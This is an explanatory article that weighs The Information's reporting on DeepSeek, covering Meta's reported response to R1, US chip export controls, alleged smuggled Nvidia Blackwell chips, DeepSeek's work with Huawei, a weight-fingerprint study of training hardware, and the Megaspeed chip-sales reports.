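# The Information's reporting on DeepSeek, Chinese AI labs and US chip export controls

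## DeepSeek's January 2025 releases and the report of Meta's "war rooms"

The Information is a US subscription news outlet that covers the technology industry, often relying on unnamed company insiders. Jessica Lessin, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, founded it in San Francisco in 2013. Starting in January 2025, its reporters wrote a series of articles about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, and about how Chinese companies get Nvidia's AI chips despite US export controls. Most of the articles are behind a paywall, so many people know them only from other outlets' summaries.

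The Information lists a year's subscription at $399, the same price as when Columbia Journalism Review profiled the outlet in 2016, and a Pro tier with databases and company org charts at $999. It writes for executives and investors, and had about 45,000 paying subscribers in 2022. The Information's *Tech Reporter, Asia*, a job advertisement, gives a figure of 700,000 "active readers", which presumably includes a great many who pay nothing. It also credits the Asia team with stories that shaped policymaking in the US and Asia. Roush (2026) reports in *The Information’s Lessin explains its growth* that Lessin, speaking of the same team, told a podcast that her reporters "were the first to report about DeepSeek".

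Jing Yang runs the Asia bureau from Hong Kong, where Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu also work; Liu covers semiconductors. In the US, Kalley Huang covers Meta and Stephanie Palazzolo writes an AI newsletter. Their stories often rely on unnamed sources. Huang's *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months* cites "three people familiar with the matter". Other articles cite "people who work at Meta" or people with "direct knowledge", and then give the company's reply or its refusal to comment. Readers learn how many sources there were and roughly how close they were to events, but usually not what their motives were or whether they showed the reporter any documents. Digiday's *How Jessica Lessin used her reporting chops to build The Information* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was a groomsman at Lessin's wedding.

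DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024, and R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. The company charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of R1's output, compared with the $60 OpenAI was charging for o1.

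US controls on AI chips date from October 2022, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded set limits on both computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, the first chip in Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia responded with a version for China, the H800, which had the H100's computing speed but less than half its link speed. In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed test, so the H800 needed a licence too. Nvidia's next substitute, the H20, was another Hopper chip, much slower at computing but with plenty of fast memory. Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence until April 2025. The next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200 and GB200, reached customers around the end of 2024 and exceeded the limits from the start. The rules did not apply to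 chips that Chinese companies already owned, or stop those companies from renting computing power in data centres abroad.

### The figure of under $6 million

By most accounts, the low price of training DeepSeek's V3 model frightened people at Meta. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time. DeepSeek's engineers assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. Pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million of those hours.

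The figure covers only the final run. The engineers stated in the same passage that it excludes earlier research and the trial experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the 2,048-chip cluster, since it counts only chip time. Training R1 added little to the cost. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 512 H800s running for about 278 hours, plus 5,000 chip hours to prepare data, which comes to just under $300,000 at the same $2 rate.

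Within those limits, the figure is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training cost to a model of V3's size and predicts about 2.5 million chip hours, close to DeepSeek's number. (Its dollar estimate, $2.9 million, is lower mainly because it assumes cheaper computing.) But the hours for one successful run don't show how much High-Flyer had spent on the work that made it possible, and a company that wanted to match DeepSeek from scratch would have had to pay for that work too.

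### The report of 26 January 2025

On Sunday 26 January, six days after R1 came out, The Information published "Meta Scrambles After Chinese AI Equals Its Own, Upending Silicon Valley", by Huang and Palazzolo. The part of the article outside the paywall says that AI researchers at Meta were "in panic mode" and that leaders of some AI teams were openly worried that the company was falling behind. It says that one of these leaders, Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, and others shared their views with "numerous colleagues".

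The fullest free second-hand account of the rest is Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers*, which Fortune ran the next day. By that account, Meta had set up four groups, or "war rooms". Two were to work out how High-Flyer had lowered the cost of training and running DeepSeek's models, so that Meta could do the same with Llama, its family of open-weight models. A third was to find out what data DeepSeek had trained on, and the fourth was to consider how Meta might restructure Llama along the lines of DeepSeek's models. Oldham reportedly worried that DeepSeek's newest model could outperform even the next version of Llama.

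Some of these claims are better sourced than others. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions two employees with direct knowledge of Meta's efforts to catch up, but attributes the account of the war rooms' tasks to a single anonymous employee. Two people close to the work are decent evidence that the effort existed. One person is weaker evidence for exactly how it was organized, since an employee on one team may know only roughly what the other three are doing. The evidence for Oldham's remark falls somewhere in between. The reporters named him and described a large audience, so an invented remark would be easy to expose, but he did not speak on the record.

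"We regularly evaluate all competitive models in our development process," a Meta spokesperson told the reporters, adding that the company had done so since it formed its generative AI group and was excited about the coming release of Llama 4. The Decoder identified the spokesperson as Jon Carvill and read the statement as playing the matter down. Meta did not deny the war rooms or Oldham's remark in the statement. The statement and the report can both be true, because AI companies routinely take rivals' models apart, and the reporters' sources described the same activity with more people and more urgency.

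A comparison with Meta's own costs makes the urgency easy to believe, and that comparison depends on V3's mixture-of-experts design. In this kind of model, designers split much of the network into many small blocks, called experts, and a trained router sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses just 37 billion for any one token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes how its router picks 8 experts out of 256.

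Meta's largest model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, had no such division and used all 405 billion parameters for every token. Training it took about 30.8 million H100 hours, eleven times DeepSeek's figure. Llama also used about eleven times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek's model, which used 37 billion. Since the two companies trained on similar amounts of text, this difference in design explains much of the gap. A paper that DeepSeek had posted a month earlier therefore contained much of what Meta's teams wanted to know about cost and architecture, but DeepSeek disclosed little about where its 14.8 trillion training tokens came from.

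### The Blind post and the retellings

Huang and Palazzolo used the word "panic" in their first sentence as well as in the headline. It had already appeared in the title of an anonymous post, *Meta genai org in panic mode*, on Blind, a forum where people verify their employer with a work email address and then write under pseudonyms. Know Your Meme dates the post to 23 January, three days before the article, and The Decoder credits it with first revealing the scramble inside Meta.

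The post's author wrote that Llama 4 was already behind V3 on benchmarks and that engineers were "moving frantically" to dissect DeepSeek and copy whatever they could. Managers, the author added, feared having to justify the cost of a group with dozens of leaders who each earned more than V3 had cost to train. The author was complaining about a bloated organisation as much as reporting on a competitor, and may have had a grudge. A work email address confirms the author's employer but doesn't show that he or she attended the meetings.

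Huang and Palazzolo's article offered firmer evidence than the Blind post. It named a director, described who was doing what, drew on sources whose jobs the reporters could check, and included a reply from the company. It is less clear whether the two accounts are independent. The person who wrote on Blind could have been one of the reporters' sources, or the sources could have picked up the phrase from the post, so it is probably too generous to count the accounts as two separate confirmations of panic.

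The retellings changed the story mostly in two respects, one of which was Zuckerberg's role. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that "Mark Zuckerberg's Meta" had assembled the four rooms, using a common journalistic way to refer to a company. Windows Central wrote that Zuckerberg himself had "reportedly assembled" them. In *Zuckerberg Convening Huge "War Rooms"*, a piece for the website Futurism, Tangermann wrote that Zuckerberg was convening them and called them huge. The accounts that lay out what the sources told The Information give him no such role and don't give the size of any room.

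Later headlines also made stronger claims about DeepSeek's performance. In the original headline, the Chinese model equalled Meta's. In Fortune's it beat everyone else, and in Futurism's it annihilated Meta's AI. Oldham had worried about a model still in development, but the Windows Central title reported that DeepSeek's AI outperforms the next Llama. Nobody outside Meta could have tested that in January, because Llama 4 did not come out until April. The timing favoured these versions, which appeared as technology shares were falling sharply, by an estimated $1 trillion according to Tangermann, and editors had an obvious use for a story about fear inside a large American company.

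### Llama 4 and after

Meta showed no panic in public. The Decoder reported that on 24 January, two days before the article, Zuckerberg had announced plans to spend $60–65 billion in 2025, to have more than 1.3 million AI chips by the end of the year, and to make Llama 4 competitive with the best models available. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called DeepSeek's success a win for open source rather than for China. The New York Times reported that some Meta engineers felt vindicated. This fits LeCun's argument, because Meta had insisted for two years that openly released models could match closed ones, and DeepSeek had now released one that did.

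These accounts do not necessarily contradict the report of war rooms, since an engineer can feel that the company's strategy was right and still be alarmed that somebody else has carried it out better. The best support for the report came on the record from Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. On Meta's earnings call of 29 January, he told analysts that DeepSeek had done a number of novel things that Meta was still digesting, and that Meta hoped to build some of DeepSeek's advances into its own systems. The article had described the same work three days earlier, though Zuckerberg did not mention war rooms or alarm.

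Oldham's reported worry was reasonable. Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, the first Llamas with a mixture-of-experts design, on 5 April 2025, about ten weeks after the article. In its launch material, Meta rated the larger model, Maverick, roughly level with DeepSeek's V3 on reasoning and coding, and it had no reasoning model to compete with R1. The reception outside Meta was poor. LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, criticised Meta for entering a version of Maverick tuned for conversation instead of the one people could download. *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*, a syndicated New York Times story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, reported that at Meta's AI conference later that month the new model fell short of rivals' models, the voice features were not ready and many developers left underwhelmed.

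Whether Llama 4 copied DeepSeek's work is less clear. Telecomlive's *How China’s DeepSeek may have made Mark Zuckerberg lose faith* summarises reports by CNBC and the Financial Times, both based on unnamed sources, that Meta tried to copy DeepSeek's techniques in Llama 4, that developers received the model badly, and that Zuckerberg then approved an overhaul of the company's AI strategy. This account closely matches the war rooms' tasks and, if correct, would mean that at least some of their findings reached the product. The switch to mixture-of-experts is weak evidence of copying by itself, because the French company Mistral had released such a model in 2023 and ten weeks is very little time to redesign a model of that size and train it from scratch. Meta may well have settled on the design before R1 appeared and borrowed narrower methods afterwards.

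In May 2025, Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) described an internal memo that split Meta's AI staff into a products team and a group for longer-term model development. Huang later reported plans for a fourth reorganisation in six months, under a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also kept using Chinese models. According to a Bloomberg report that Sherwood News summarised, the new unit was training its next model partly by distillation, that is, on the outputs of other developers' models, including Alibaba's Qwen. By June 2026, a year after Zuckerberg brought in the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang to run the effort, Meta had produced Muse Spark, which Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called its most credible model yet.

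All of this supports the January article's central claim that influential people at Meta thought a Chinese competitor had caught up with them and were working hard to learn how. It is much weaker evidence about China. The sources were Meta employees, who knew the mood inside their company and its unreleased model. They knew only what DeepSeek had published and what they could learn by running its models. They could not see its finances or how many chips it owned, a question The Information covered in later reporting.

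Meta was also unusually exposed because it gave Llama away in the hope that developers would build on it. A better free model therefore hurt Meta more directly than it hurt OpenAI or Google, which sold access to closed models. The trouble that followed Llama 4 suggests that part of the alarm came from weakness at Meta, which makes the alarm a poor measure of DeepSeek's strength. When Huang and Palazzolo wrote that Meta was falling behind in "the AI race", they were comparing it with rival companies, but many readers took this as a statement about the United States and China.

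A claim about Chinese developers as a group needs evidence from several of them. In *Chinese AI groups get creative to drive down cost of models*, Olcott (2025) reported in the Financial Times that 01.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance had also cut the cost of running their models despite the chip curbs. 01.ai's Yi-Lightning cost 14 cents per million tokens to run, against $4.40 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. These lower running costs don't show whether any of the companies could get enough chips to train the next generation of models.

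## DeepSeek's chips: reports of shortage, smuggled Blackwells and a turn to Huawei

From June 2025 to October 2026, The Information repeatedly covered where DeepSeek would get the chips for its next models. Its reporters described a shortage of Nvidia chips, then a plan to train on Huawei's, then the use of smuggled Blackwells, and finally a closer partnership with Huawei. These reports seem at first to conflict, because a company that can get thousands of Nvidia's best chips does not obviously have a shortage, and one that is switching to Huawei should have less need of smugglers.

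### The shortage and the first Huawei report

On 26 June 2025, two months after the H20 came under the licence rule, Qianer Liu and Juro Osawa published "DeepSeek's Progress Stalled by U.S. Export Controls" in The Information. Their opening was more cautious than the headline. They wrote that the latest controls "may have curbed DeepSeek's rise, at least for now", and that China's shortage of Nvidia server chips might make R2, the expected successor to R1, spread through the country more slowly than R1 had. They attributed this to unnamed employees, without saying in the opening how many.

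This claim is about running a model, not training one. A developer trains a model on a single large cluster, but running it for users takes more chips, and when the model is open-weight, many of those chips belong to other companies. A shortage across China could have limited the use of R2 even if DeepSeek had enough chips to finish developing it. Readers who saw only the headline would have concluded that DeepSeek's research had stopped.

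The same article apparently also blamed the delay on the CEO's dissatisfaction with the model's progress. The *'DeepSeek' directory* on gwern.net lists a 2025 summary headlined "DeepSeek R2 Launch Stalled As CEO Balks at Progress, The Information Reports". Too little computing power can cause such dissatisfaction, but so can an idea that didn't work. DeepSeek seems never to have released a model called R2, so nobody can check the forecast about its adoption. The company instead released V3.1 and V3.2, and then V4, which can either answer at once or reason at length.

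Liu and Osawa reported on 29 August 2025, citing three people with knowledge of the effort, that DeepSeek had decided to train some of its models on Huawei's chips. Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. The reporters noted that the decision followed government pressure on Chinese technology companies. This pressure gives DeepSeek a reason to publicise any work with Huawei and keep quiet about any dependence on American chips. The report described only a decision about some models, so it left open how much training DeepSeek would move.

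### The Blackwell report of December 2025

The Information made its most serious claim about DeepSeek on 10 December 2025, in an article credited to its staff and headlined "DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model". It cited six people with knowledge of the matter, twice as many as in August, who said DeepSeek had been developing its next major model on "several thousand" Blackwells. They said the chips had first gone to data centres in unnamed countries that could legally buy them, where people took the servers apart, and that the equipment had then entered China in pieces. Bloomberg's summary from the same day, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), adds that the chips had passed an inspection by companies that develop server equipment before the dismantling.

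The article claims that the model ran on Blackwells and that the chips were smuggled. Anyone who worked on the model would probably know which chips it ran on, because engineers have to fit their code to the chip. Far fewer people would know how the chips had reached the building. The Information attributed both claims to "the people", so readers can't tell how many of the six had seen any part of the smuggling and how many had only heard about it from colleagues.

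The reported quantity, "several thousand" Blackwells, is believable. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, and "several thousand" probably means at least that many chips, perhaps two or three times as many, each much faster than an H800. V4, the model DeepSeek was working on, needed the extra computing power. Its larger version uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, compared with 37 billion and 14.8 trillion for V3. Training computation is roughly proportional to the product of these two figures, so the larger V4 took about three times as much as V3. A few thousand Blackwells could do that in a couple of months. That is a small number of chips by American standards, a tiny fraction of what Meta alone had planned to own by the end of 2025.

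Nvidia told The Information that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia's answer deserves some weight because the company knows its customers and can follow up tips. But Nvidia commented only on the smuggling route and did not say whether DeepSeek had Blackwells. If the chips did pass inspection abroad before they were moved, the report could be right even though Nvidia saw nothing wrong. Nvidia was also pressing the US government to let it sell more chips to China, and evidence of large-scale smuggling would have embarrassed the company.

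A senior Trump administration official backed part of the report ten weeks later. The official said anonymously on 23 February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells and that the chips were "likely" clustered at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. Nvidia declined to comment this time, and DeepSeek again did not respond.

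Reuters called this confirmation by the US government, which is fair for the use of the chips but too strong for the smuggling. The official would not say how the government had got its information or how DeepSeek had got the chips. The location matters most, because Blackwells in Inner Mongolia must have crossed the Chinese border and the US had not licensed any for export to China, but the official hedged on the location. It also isn't clear that the official's information was independent of The Information's. American agencies may have had their own intelligence, or they may have spoken to some of the same six people.

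### V4 and Huawei's chips

Several forecasts put V4's release too early. On 9 January 2026 The Information reported, from two people with direct knowledge of the plan, that DeepSeek would launch V4 "in the coming weeks". DeepSeek released a preview fifteen weeks later, on 24 April. Reuters' February article said the model could arrive as soon as the following week, which was almost two months too early. In a report of 3 April, Liu expected V4 "in the next few weeks", and the preview came out three weeks later. The January sources may still have described the plan accurately, since release dates slip.

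Liu began the April article "DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei" with its central claim, that V4 would be able to run on Huawei's latest chips, and cited no one for it. The claim proved correct within hours of V4's release. Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that Huawei had held a livestream the same day to announce "day zero" support for V4 on two new chips, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT. According to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*, Huawei also offered reference code for companies that wanted to train V4 further on its A3 Supernode, a large cluster of Ascend chips.

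DeepSeek's own account is much narrower. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), mentions Huawei's chips when describing a way to speed up mixture-of-experts models. The experts sit on different chips, so data has to travel between chips at every layer. DeepSeek's engineers split the experts into small groups, or waves, so that the chips can compute on one wave while the data for the next is still on its way. They tested this on Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips and measured a speedup of 1.5 to 1.73 times on ordinary inference (running a finished model). They published code only for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform.

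EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) described the test as a symbolic break from reliance on Nvidia, and noted that DeepSeek had never before named the two companies' chips together in this way. This was a real change in what DeepSeek was willing to publish, but it is very weak evidence about training.

The V3 report named the training chip, the number of chips and the hours used. The V4 report's chapters on training list batch sizes, learning rates and token counts, but don't name the chip. However, in explaining how DeepSeek made the backward pass reproducible, the report describes separate memory buffers for each "SM", Nvidia's term for a processor core. The backward pass, the step that uses a model's errors to adjust its weights, happens only in training. This suggests that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for at least part of the training, though they could have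 been Hopper as easily as Blackwell.

DeepSeek has also not confirmed the August 2025 report that it would train on Ascend chips. Analysts at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, looked for hardware disclosures among its 4,000 most-downloaded models as of early May 2026. Their report, *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, identifies Zhipu as the only notable developer that had documented training on Ascend chips. It lists DeepSeek as an example of a company that is widely reported to have done so but has not disclosed it. Other engineers have since shown that part of the training can be done on Ascend chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training for the V4 models on a large Ascend system. Post-training is the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, and it takes far less computation than pre-training.

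The Information's next report, *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* (September 2026), implies that DeepSeek's move to Huawei for training had not gone far. Two people said that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter. If deliveries had yet to start, whatever DeepSeek trained on Ascend after August 2025 was probably small or experimental.

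DeepSeek had begun its first search for outside money in April, and within a week The Information had raised the valuation it reported from more than $10 billion to more than $20 billion. Investors would have worried about a company that depended on chips it could not legally buy, so Liang had good reason to tell them that the dependence would soon end.

The Information's October report, *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*, is also based on two people's accounts. It describes close work between the companies on the design of future chips. DeepSeek's published work makes this easy to believe. The V4 report gives hardware makers detailed advice, for example that 1 gigabyte per second of link bandwidth is enough for every 6.1 trillion operations per second of computing, and that any more is largely wasted. The advice is addressed to chip vendors in general, but Huawei has the strongest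 reason to listen because Nvidia can't sell DeepSeek its best chips.

### The fingerprint in the weights

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a nonprofit called Unemployment Labs, found a way to investigate DeepSeek's training hardware without the company's help. His Unemployment Labs study, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (12 November 2026), relies on the models' published weights, not on leaks or insiders.

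The method relies on how engineers set up a model before training. Software fills the model with random-looking numbers, which a formula generates from a starting number called the seed. The same seed with the same settings always gives the same result. A GPU generates these numbers with many parallel workers, called threads, and a chip with more cores uses more threads. Owen (2026) gives the counts in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*. Hopper chips such as the H100 and H800 have 132 cores and use 270,336 threads, or 2,048 per core. The B200 and B300 have 148 cores and use 303,104 threads, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152 cores and use 311,296.

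The number of threads determines where each random number goes. In a simplified version, every thread writes one value before the first thread writes its second, which goes into position 270,337 on a Hopper chip and 303,105 on a B200. With the same seed, the two chips produce the same numbers but put most of them in different positions, so anyone who can recover the arrangement can work out the thread count and, from that, the type of chip.

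Training changes most of the weights but leaves traces of their starting values. Some entries, such as those for words that never appeared in training, stay almost exactly the same. The others keep a faint statistical relationship to their starting values. DePue searched roughly 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced these traces, then tested it, unchanged, on weights he had kept out of the search.

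With so many attempts, some combinations will fit by luck. DePue calculated that the best lucky fit should reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result lies from ordinary random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models that matched Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, which makes the matches very hard to dismiss as chance. He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it agreed with the disclosure every time.

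| Company | Earlier model that matched Hopper | Models that matched Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more training, so the six cases are not entirely separate. The switch was not universal in China, since the newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper.

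The evidence is strongest for V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's two models. DePue reproduced its pattern on a physical Blackwell chip, which he did for only one other model, Kimi K3. He also ruled out the only alternative he had found, AMD's MI300X, which produces the same layout when configured to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. Nvidia's and AMD's chips do one calculation slightly differently. Owen reports that DePue found 377 values in V4-Flash where this difference would show, of which 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The test was inconclusive for V4-Pro and the other four models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them, since a developer would have had to configure an entire cluster in an unusual way, and the US also restricts exports of the MI300X to China.

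The fingerprint identifies the chip that created the starting weights. Engineers normally create them on the cluster where they are about to train, so a Blackwell fingerprint suggests training on Blackwell, but a company could create the weights on one system and train on another. DePue says this in his summary, then describes the six models in his first finding as "Blackwell-trained". Press accounts tended to repeat the stronger claim. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, for instance, called the study strong evidence that the companies had used the chips for training.

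DePue states that he can't establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the export rules. A Blackwell leaves the same pattern in Inner Mongolia as in a rented data centre abroad. V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300 and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, so DeepSeek apparently had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system. They may have come from different places or by different means.

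DePue's estimates of scale agree with The Information's figure but don't independently confirm it. He estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells and V4-Flash on 1,000 to 1,500, with possible ranges of 750 to 6,000 and 250 to 4,500. He calculated these numbers from the size of the models and the amount of training text, assuming the chips were Blackwells, so the fingerprint itself isn't evidence of several thousand chips. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. DeepSeek said those were H800s. The Hopper match is consistent with that but can't prove it, because the H100, which the US had banned from China, leaves an identical trace.

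The study is the best support so far for the claim in The Information's December report that DeepSeek had Blackwells and used them on the model it was then building. It adds more than another anonymous source would because it relies on a different kind of evidence. It also bears out the official's February warning, at least partly. DeepSeek left the training chip out of its technical report, but a trace of it remained in the weights.

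### How the reports fit together

The reports of a shortage and of smuggling are compatible because they concern different chips. Liu and Osawa's June report was about the servers Chinese customers would use to run R2. A few thousand Blackwells in one training cluster would not have helped those customers. Scarcity also gives a company a motive to smuggle. Saif Khan, a technology official in the Biden White House, made this argument to Reuters in February, saying the reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed how badly China lacked chips of its own.

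Huawei's role also makes sense when running models is considered separately from training them. By April 2026, V4 could run on Ascend chips, which eased the problem Liu and Osawa had described the previous June, but training remained harder. Saleem (2026), in *DeepSeek CEO Believes NVIDIA Is Now "Digging Its Own Grave"*, reports Liang's view that one Nvidia GB300 equals four of Huawei's Ascend 950s. At that rate, DeepSeek would need about 12,000 Ascends to replace 3,000 GB300s, along with the software to make them work together. A company in this position would plausibly train on whatever Blackwells it could get while helping Huawei build better chips.

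The August 2025 report is the hardest to reconcile with the others, since no one has identified a DeepSeek model trained on Ascend chips and Liang was still waiting for training chips a year later. It would conflict with them only if DeepSeek had trained V4 itself on Huawei's hardware, which Liu and Osawa did not claim.

Only the smuggling claim could be false without affecting the rest of the account. If DeepSeek had rented its Blackwells in another country, the shortage, the fingerprint and the work with Huawei would look the same. But six unnamed people described how the chips got into China, and an American official thought they were probably in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek, which could say where it trained V4, did not respond to The Information or Reuters.

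## How other Chinese companies reached Nvidia chips: the reports of 2026

DeepSeek could have trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells or on Blackwells it rented in another country. Renting them abroad was usually legal until November 2026. That month, The Information published several articles about Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. The articles concern Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars that Chinese companies used, but here too it is often unclear whether the chips were inside or outside China.

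### Licensed sale, remote access and smuggling

A licensed sale needs permission from Beijing as well as Washington. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. According to *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled Nvidia Chips*, the US government would receive 25% of the revenue, and the ban on Blackwell chips stayed in place.

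Beijing wanted its companies to buy domestic chips and was slow to let in Nvidia's H200s. In January 2026, a Reuters story republished as *AI Innovator DeepSeek Added to China's List for Nvidia H200 Chips* reported that officials had conditionally approved more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and some for DeepSeek. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said his company had not heard of any such approval. In July, *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI* (Li, 2026) described China as still preparing to admit a limited number.

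ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's US licence reportedly covers up to 100,000 chips, but most of them must stay outside the mainland. They must stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Licensed sales have therefore put far fewer chips in the mainland than the licences cover.

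Remote access was legal for longer because the original controls restricted where chips could go, but not who could use them over a network. In 2023 the US added rules against shipping restricted chips acquired on a Chinese company's behalf, but these did not fully cover renting (Reuters in AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, 2026). A Singapore company could therefore buy chips for its own data centre and rent them to Alibaba, though buying them for Alibaba from the start was harder to defend.

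Smuggling restricted chips into China has been illegal under US law since the export controls began. The Information was reporting on the trade by 2024, and its *DeepSeek Spurs Black Market Demand for Nvidia Gaming Chips in China* extended the coverage to cheaper chips. Smugglers can move chips into China after a lawful purchase abroad, as reportedly happened with DeepSeek's Blackwells, so a sales record from Singapore or Malaysia doesn't show where the chips ended up.

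### The report of 240,000 chips

Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of a Chinese video game company and took its present name in March 2023, with Alice Huang as managing director and owner, according to *The mysterious woman at the center of Nvidia's Chinese spy scandal* (Scribner, 2026). Swiftdata bought it that November, and Huang soon resigned as a director, but employees told the Wall Street Journal that she kept running the business. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, long after she resigned as a director, which fits the employees' account.

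The Information did not break the Megaspeed story. *Who is Alice Huang, the exec accused of spying on Nvidia's CEO?* (2026), a Reuters article in The Business Times, credits the New York Times with reporting in October 2025 that US authorities were investigating whether the company helped Chinese customers get controlled chips.

Around 10 November 2026, The Information published a much larger claim. The headline of *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* describes the chips as sales to China, and the opening refers to the shipment of "at least $7.5 billion" worth. (The two Huangs are not related.) The Information reported that companies linked to Alice Huang had brought these chips into China since 2023 and that some of the companies served Alibaba and Tencent. The number of chips circulated mostly through second-hand reports. Tom's Hardware's *Alice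 Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* puts it at 240,000, mostly H100s and H200s.

These two figures imply a price of about $31,000 a chip. For comparison, The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) says Reuters found eight-chip servers worth up to $450,000 each, or about $56,000 a chip, in Chinese financial records. That price includes the rest of the server and possibly a reseller's markup, so about $31,000 for a Hopper chip alone is believable. This is a weak check, though, because whoever made the estimate may have calculated the value from the number of chips, or the reverse.

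A bigger problem is that it is unclear whether "into China" means the chips physically entered the country. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) relays a Korean broadcast that cited The Information and Reuters. According to this account, the network supplied Chinese companies with chips or with access to their computing power, and the broadcaster did not establish how much hardware had physically reached China. The account is third-hand and comes from a minor outlet, so it can't settle what The Information's reporters found. But if the $7.5 billion includes rented chips that stayed in Southeast Asia, it combines a mostly legal trade with one that was not.

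Other totals in circulation measure different things:

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than $4.8 billion | Nvidia chips that Megaspeed bought | Scribner |
| At least $7.5 billion | About 240,000 chips reportedly brought into China by companies linked to Alice Huang | The Information |
| $13.3 billion | Contracts in Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025 | AsiaOne |
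| About $4.2 billion | Advance payments by Alibaba's subsidiary Apex to Megaspeed and other companies | AsiaOne |
| $270 million | Servers and modules in Chinese financing records | The Korea Times |

If Megaspeed bought about $4.8 billion of chips, other companies must account for at least $2.7 billion of The Information's total, unless Megaspeed bought more after that count. The $13.3 billion figure is not a better measure of Megaspeed's chip purchases, because it comes from 110 contract approvals and includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'*). Reuters, which obtained the records, could not tell which deals Megaspeed had fulfilled, and the records do not show any hardware reaching China.

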